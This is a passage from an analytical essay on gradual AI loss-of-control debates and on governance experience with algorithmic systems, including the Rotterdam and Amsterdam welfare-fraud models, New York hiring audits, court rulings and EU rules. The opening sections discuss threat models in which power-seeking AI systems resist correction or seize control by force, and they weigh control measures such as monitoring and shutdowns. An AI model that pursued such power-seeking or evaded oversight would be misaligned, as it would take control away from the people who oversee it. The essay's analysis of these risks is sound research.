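Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios pay too little attention to resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition. He also thinks that people will react to AI before it arrives, much as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can cause it to fail. The largest upheaval could then come from conflict over what people expect AI to do.

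The objection is partly fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail. The pauses of 2026 and the employees' call for a slower pace are examples of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. But resistance doesn't necessarily make the outcome safer. Christiano expected an unrecoverable breakdown to come during a conflict or some other crisis. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a less smooth path, but has no way of estimating how often it would end well.

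### Whether lasting harm requires AI that seeks power

Some forum readers have argued that the slow decline is not a separate danger. Society may depend on AI too much to stop using it, but people can still fix the AI they use. Abolishing video recommendations would be very hard, for example, but YouTube could change its system, which had started out maximising clicks, to learn from human feedback as well. For a fault to last for centuries, something would have to keep defeating every attempt to fix it. On this view, the obvious candidate is an AI system that seeks power, so the slow decline becomes permanent only if it leads to the sudden breakdown.

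Christiano's comments partly support this view. He agreed that AI systems would probably seize control by force soon after the slow decline, perhaps within about a year, and that his description was misleading on this point. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought it was the last time people could act. Another commenter thought any middle stage would be unstable, because people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to improve their other systems and undo the damage, while people who could no longer do that would lose their remaining control.

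Kulveit and colleagues disagree that a power grab is necessary. They argue that competition between companies and between states is enough, even if each AI system does what it is told. Their argument convincingly shows how most people could lose their influence. If a small group commands obedient AI and no longer needs anyone else as a worker, taxpayer or soldier, it can ignore them for a very long time. But humanity would not have lost control in that case, because the group would still have it, even though power would be extremely concentrated.

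It is harder to see how everyone could lose control permanently while AI systems still obeyed them. Every leader could order a change, so the loss would last only as long as leaders failed to agree on one. Rivalry could prevent agreement for decades, and lost skills could make change harder each year. Permanent failure still seems much less likely unless the systems resist. But a harm that lasted 30 years would last the rest of many people's lives, and preventing it doesn't depend on settling whether the loss of control could be permanent.

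People also disagree about how bad a permanent decline would be. Clarke considers possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world much better than today's, in which people corrected the proxies along the way until the proxies captured much of what people value. He compares police departments, where pressure to improve crime figures led officers to misreport crimes, with universities, where pressure to publish has distorted research but useful research continues. Which comparison fits better may depend on how many people can still check the results for themselves.

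### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades. Electric power did little for productivity during its first 40 years or so, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old.

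Slow adoption would give people time to find errors and write rules. But an institution that is cautious about complex models can still rely on a bad simple one, and some harmful systems in public services have spread quickly. Robodebt used only arithmetic, and it went from its first pilots to 20,000 notices a week in under two years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked far more accurate in testing because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

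Their answer to Christiano depends more on control than on speed. They accept that a person who must approve every decision will either approve without scrutiny or lose out to a faster competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdowns, and they predict that supervising AI will become a growing share of human work. If that prediction is right, Kulveit and colleagues' central claim fails, because companies and governments would still need people, who would keep their bargaining power. The claim becomes much stronger if AI also takes over most of the supervision.

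Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to help, since a badly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this prediction. Market pressure works less well when customers cannot see the harm or when someone else suffers it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is such a case, because it is hard to prove what a feed has done to people, and neither the market nor regulators corrected it in time. The slow decline Christiano describes would be even harder to detect than the effects of a feed.

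Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also excludes military AI, although the argument that states could stop needing their citizens depends heavily on automated armies and police. They think systemic harms such as inequality and mass surveillance will be extremely serious but are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. The essay makes no claim about what comes after the next few decades, so they could be right about that period without ruling out a later loss of control.

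Later replies have not settled how fast AI will spread. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first solving alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum essay, suggests that the idea is popular because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on how quickly hospitals or companies adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor have also objected to weak arguments on their own side. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that people who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it, since it did not depend on any one model.

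The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* separates its prediction about jobs, which relies on slow adoption, from its argument about safety, which relies on resilience (many separate defences across society). The paper warns that governments must either invest heavily in resilience or face harsher and less effective measures later. Evidence of rapid adoption would therefore weaken the jobs prediction more than the safety argument, though rapid adoption would also leave less time to build the defences.

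Both sides have suggested things to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor want to track how quickly people adopt new uses of AI, but the working-hours figure from 2024 is too old to show the current pace. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and AI's share of the economy, separate from the shares of labour and capital. They would also use the complexity of new laws as a proxy for whether people can still understand them. A rising share of AI decisions would not by itself show a loss of control, because people might still be able to reverse those decisions. To find out, a company or ministry could regularly switch off an important AI system and see whether its staff can still do the work.

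## What governance has tried, from a city's pilot to the EU AI Act

Researchers disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, but governments have already tried to prevent smaller failures with tests before a system goes into use, audits while it runs, court cases after it has done harm, and rules for companies whose systems reach millions of people. The best evidence on tests and audits comes from two Dutch cities and New York. Most of the rules for large platforms and AI developers are too new to have a comparable record.

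### Rotterdam and selective labels

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and investigates some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build to choose many of the people it investigated. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code, and the city accidentally disclosed the training data. The model calculated a risk score from 315 variables, including age, sex, Dutch skills and caseworkers' opinions. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), from the same investigation, explains that the software recorded any comment in one field as a 1 and an empty field as a 0. A caseworker's praise for someone's motivation therefore affected the score in the same way as criticism.

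The model learned from 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. About half of them had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. Its labels were selective, since the city knew the outcomes only for people it had chosen to examine. Let Y be 1 if a person has broken a rule, X the person's recorded characteristics, and S be 1 if the city has investigated the person. The city needed the first of these probabilities, but its data could only give it the second:

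$$P(Y=1 \mid X=x) \qquad\qquad P(Y=1 \mid X=x,\; S=1)$$

They are equal only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the city's choice of whom to investigate was unrelated to whether they had broken the rules.

Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have broken a rule. The city investigates 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It investigates 1,000 women after tips from neighbours and finds 500. A model trained on these cases will rate women as two and a half times as risky as men, and more data collected the same way will only make the error look better supported.

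Rotterdam had found its cases through random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups' data this had distorted, but the training data clearly had too few young people. It included 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Age nevertheless influenced the scores more than any other variable, and young people got the highest scores.

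Selective labels also make it difficult to test whether a model does better than people. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if a judge releases him, so nobody can check an algorithm's predictions for the defendants who were jailed. The paper's solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, a strict one releases 80, and defendants are assigned to judges at random. Researchers know what happened to all 90 defendants the lenient judge released, so they can have the algorithm pick ten of them to jail and compare the outcomes of the remaining 80 with those of the strict judge's 80.

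A welfare office has the simpler option of investigating some people at random. Rotterdam did this, but mixed the results with all its other cases in the training data.

The city evaluated the model and found it 50% more accurate than random selection. If "accurate" refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, 100 investigations would have found about 32 violations instead of 21. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the model's performance, called it "essentially random guessing". People who struggled with Dutch were about twice as likely as fluent speakers to be in the high-risk group. The city did not release the outcomes for each group, so the journalists could not tell whether some groups had actually broken the rules more often. Rotterdam changed the model's variables four times and suspended it in 2021, after a critical outside review and the city's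 own tests.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam began to design a similar system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. Caseworkers there read each new welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped Smart Check would send fewer people to investigators and find more errors among them. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

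The model used 15 variables, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that officials could understand. But they trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so its labels were selective too. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

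The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It wrote that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

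That spring, the city tested the model on recent applications without affecting the applicants. The city's analysts could choose among several definitions of fairness, and the table shows how the first model performed on four of them.

| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the group does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
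| Of those who should not be investigated, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Of those it flags, what share should not be investigated? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth. The city decided to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice has a cost, because the measures are linked:

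$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{share of flags that are wrong}$$

If the model wrongly flags 14% of applicants in each group but still flags 50% of non-Dutch and 35% of Dutch applicants overall, then 28% of its flags are wrong for non-Dutch applicants and 40% for Dutch applicants. Equalizing either the share of applicants wrongly flagged or the share of flags that are wrong leaves a gap in the other, unless the model also flags both groups equally often.

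To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved an investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse among the other cases. In tests, the two groups were then almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. However, the groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. The disadvantage for full-time parents, whom the correction was not meant to protect, also grew.

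The same tests showed bias among the caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model now appeared fairer than the caseworkers, and it was 20% more accurate in internal tests.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications in the middle of 2023. The model sent more people to investigators rather than fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

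Lighthouse Reports thinks part of the failure would have been easy to fix. The model was trained on data in which over half the cases deserved an investigation, so its threshold for flagging an application was probably too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have led to fewer investigations. The new bias is harder to explain, and some of it could have been chance. Suppose the model scored 800 women and 800 men, and wrongly flagged 17% of the women and 14% of the men. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a difference at least that large would appear about 10% of the time.

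In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project, although the pilot's manager had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's safeguards worked in one respect, because the city set goals, measured the results and stopped when the model fell short. Rotterdam, by contrast, had used its model for four years. But Amsterdam then returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals, and it repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant quoted by the Pulitzer Center, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials.

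One answer is that a city can switch a model off before anyone depends on it, but somebody still has to process the applications. A model also applies the same bias to everyone, while caseworkers' biases may partly cancel out. Neither point justifies leaving the caseworkers' bias alone once the city had measured it. The Participation Council's members had said all along that the existing process was discriminatory. They wanted the city to work on people's actual difficulties, such as having to report every small change in their circumstances.

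### Registers, impact assessments and incident reports

Public registers are supposed to let outsiders find out which automated systems a government uses. The Dutch national register's entry for Smart Check, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model's data sources, its purpose and the assessments the city carried out, and gives its status as "out of use". The entry was updated in September 2025, almost two years after the city abandoned the model, but it still states that the model judges applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. It does not mention the pilot's results, so readers can't tell whether the model did what the city had hoped.

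A register also depends on officials to report their systems. A state audit found that New York City relied on its agencies to disclose their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number. The increase could mean that agencies had become more honest or that they had bought more tools. An auditor could tell which by comparing the register with the city's contracts and payments.

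In an impact assessment, an organisation describes a planned system, the people it could harm and the measures that would protect them. Amsterdam did several, covering privacy, human rights and AI. They led the city to consider problems such as automation bias, for which it planned staff training. But the city could not have predicted from them that a model which passed its tests would become biased against different groups in use. Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, told the university's news site that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened (Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*). If she is right, assessments need to be repeated after launch, and whoever does them needs the authority to stop the system if the results are bad.

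Incident reporting is meant to catch what the earlier checks missed. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Such incidents include deaths, major disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Reporting works best when the failure is obvious, as after a crash. It would have missed the bias in the hospital algorithm, which no doctor could see in a single patient, so governments also need regular comparisons of outcomes between groups.

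### New York City's hiring audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers have been allowed to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if the tool has passed through an independent audit within the past year. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, guidance from DCWP, the agency that enforces the rule, explains that employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

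Auditors must calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

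Very few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer needs an audit only if the tool's score replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. A company that gives the score a weight of 40% and the interview 30% needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but reverses those weights does not. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and a missing audit could also mean that an employer has no such tool or has hidden the report deep in its website. The study calls this "null compliance", because researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

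A company that suspected its tool was biased would also have good reason not to check. The fine could reach at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost an employer far more, and a published audit might help the people suing. Enforcement relied on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

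State auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17.

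### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 bias audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Finding them took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central collection and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report had found that over 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.

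Employers' published results looked reassuring, with 96% of the impact ratios above 0.8 in an earlier set of 13 reports. But Gerchick and colleagues found that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, which could hide a problem. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women advance, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. If the tool also rejected 200 applicants who did not state their sex, and all of them were women, the true ratio would be 0.70.

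The prescribed measure can also differ from how an employer uses the tool. For tools that score applicants, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25, and an accurate audit would still miss this discrimination.

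No one can therefore tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. It did produce the first public data on many of these tools, and its failures are fairly easy to identify. A better law would require every employer that uses such software to disclose it, put all the audits in one public archive, and measure outcomes at the cut-off the employer actually uses.

### Courts, explanations and liability

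If earlier checks fail, people can go to court. In *NJCM and others v. the Netherlands* (2020), the Hague District Court ruled on SyRI, a government system that combined personal data from many public bodies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers had sued the state. The government would not disclose how the risk model worked or which factors it used. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that nobody could check whether the system intruded on people's private lives more than necessary. It also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The court held that the law behind the system breached the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government did not appeal.

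The case shows that plaintiffs can stop a system without proving how it harmed any particular person, which is useful when the system is secret. But the ruling came more than five years after the government set out SyRI's legal basis, and it did not prohibit risk scoring in general. Rotterdam kept using its own model until the following year.

European data protection law also gives people the right to object to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve what the software has effectively decided, which matters because reviewers often follow the software's recommendation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*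 (2025), the court added that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result, and that providing a complicated formula is not enough.

Individual rights, including the right to an explanation of this kind, work best against errors that show up in a single file. An explanation could have shown a Dutch parent that her signature was missing, but it would not have helped a Black patient discover that White patients with the same score were healthier, because that requires other people's records.

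Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it. The EU's revised *Product Liability Directive* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If the technology is so complex that an injured person would have great difficulty proving a defect, a court can presume one. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wrongly stopped benefit or a rejected job application. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make other claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. For most harms in welfare and hiring, people in Europe must still rely on national law and show who was at fault.

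### Rules for large platforms and AI developers

Some newer laws apply only to the companies with the widest reach or the most capable models. The table lists the main ones.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks every year, and pay for an independent audit | 2023 |
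| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and users of AI in areas such as welfare, hiring and policing | Manage risks, check data quality, ensure human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | January 2026 |
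| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | Publish safety plans, report incidents | January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | September 2026, voluntary |

The Digital Services Act (DSA) lists four kinds of systemic risk: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public well-being. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it looks at how a service affects society rather than only at how capable a model is. A platform therefore has to consider its ranking system even if the underlying model is simple. Critics reply that the DSA never defines systemic risk, which leaves platforms and regulators a lot of room to negotiate.

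In December 2025 the European Commission issued the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The Commission didn't have to prove how X's feed had affected public debate, which suggests that duties like these are the easiest to enforce. Access to data could still matter more than the fine, since researchers need it to measure whether a ranking changes what publishers write.

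The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is easy to check, but it is a proxy for how much harm a model could do. Hacker and colleagues point out that more efficient training can produce a highly capable model below the threshold. A smaller system built into critical infrastructure could also do more damage than a large one that few people use. The threshold is already under review.

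The rules for high-risk systems cover much more of what went wrong in the Dutch and American cases. They were due to apply to areas such as welfare, hiring and policing from August 2026, but the EU postponed them after the Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a city could introduce a model like Rotterdam's without the act's checks, though it would still have to obey equality and data protection law.

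US states have acted before the federal government. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so one fine could cost them at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. Both laws mainly address disasters that the most advanced models might cause, so neither would have applied to the hospital algorithm or to a hiring tool.

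The voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House is weaker still, because it has no legal force. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its promises of internal controls and outside auditors. Its main value may be that a company that breaks a public promise has to explain itself. The race model suggests this will matter least to a company that sees its rivals' caution as an opportunity.

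### What financial supervisors can do about shared dependence

Financial regulators have more experience with failures that spread between institutions. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced limits that pause trading in a share if its price moves too far too quickly. These limits work even if no single program is at fault, because they respond to the combined effect of all the trading. They also give people time to decide whether a price makes sense. Hospitals and welfare offices have nothing similar, although a city could cap how many families lose their benefits in a month before somebody reviews the cases.

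Regulators can also map which firms depend on which suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use these registers to find suppliers that many firms rely on and place them under direct oversight. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the largest cloud companies.

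Such a map can show that 200 banks would have trouble if one data centre failed, but not whether their models would make the same mistake. Banks that buy from different suppliers may still use models trained on similar data, and language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. A supervisor would have to test for this by giving several banks' models the same simulated crisis and comparing their responses.

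### Objections to assessing one system at a time

Most of these measures examine a single system, so they can miss harm that arises between systems. Ten employers could each publish a clean audit and still all reject the same good candidate. Hacker and colleagues distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise: one widely used model, several models that fail together, a model inside a large platform, and a model inside an institution such as a police force. They want risk assessments to cover all four. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents scenarios in which risks emerge from many AI agents interacting. In one of them, agents in a welfare system gradually begin to give people social scores. Because these scenarios are imagined, they are more useful for deciding which risks to look for than for estimating how likely those risks are.

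Audits of individual systems are worth keeping, even though the objection is right about what they miss. The hospital algorithm, Rotterdam's model and Robodebt all had faults that a proper examination of that one system could have found. Checks between systems are also harder to design. Economists, engineers and lawyers can describe the same systemic risk in incompatible ways, and a regulator has no obvious way to choose between their descriptions. A practical start would be to collect individual audit results in one place, in a common format, so that someone can compare them.

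### Audits as proxies

Passing an audit can become a goal in itself. Gerchick and colleagues cite the worry that auditors could practise "discrimination-hacking", trying different data or models until the numbers look good. New York employers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose customers. Amsterdam's team didn't cheat, but it focused on one measure of fairness for nationality and made the model worse for parents.

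Company accounts have the same weakness, but few people think companies should stop publishing them. The remedies are also similar. A regulator can assign the auditor, choose the sample, and check some measures it has not announced in advance. Outsiders should be able to repeat the work. Amsterdam came close to this when it ran journalists' tests on its confidential records and gave the journalists the totals. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, which is useful for the public to know.

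### The costs of rules and of delay

Compliance can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. A $50,000 audit would add $5 per applicant for a vendor that screens 10,000 people a year, but five cents for one that screens a million. The smaller vendor may have to raise its prices or close, so a rule meant to make hiring fairer could increase monoculture by leaving more employers using the same model.

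Lawmakers have partly dealt with this by setting size thresholds. The DSA's strictest duties start at 45 million users, and California's at $500 million in revenue. But size thresholds don't suit public services, where a model used by a single city can ruin lives. It makes more sense there to base duties on what the system decides, and to help small organisations with shared test data or public auditors. The Dutch childcare scandal has cost the government far more than the €535,000 Amsterdam spent finding out that its model did not work.

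Delay can also do harm. If a model would have been fairer or more accurate than caseworkers, every year of further testing leaves people with the worse process. An Amsterdam resident who is wrongly suspected is no better off because a caseworker made the mistake instead of a model. Supporters of automation can reasonably say that rules should compare a system with what it replaces rather than with a perfect system.

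In Amsterdam, though, testing showed that the model was not better. Without a pilot, the city might have relied for years on the model's good results on past data. A city can also reduce the harm from waiting by running a model alongside its staff without acting on the scores, while investigating a random sample of applications to see whether the model or the staff were right. In Amsterdam, that would have produced evidence about the caseworkers as well. The random investigations would burden some innocent people, so the city would have to keep the sample small and the checks light.

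A city choosing between a model and a caseworker to look for fraud could also use a model for a different purpose. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied for it. Such a system would still make mistakes, but a person it wrongly selected would receive an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.
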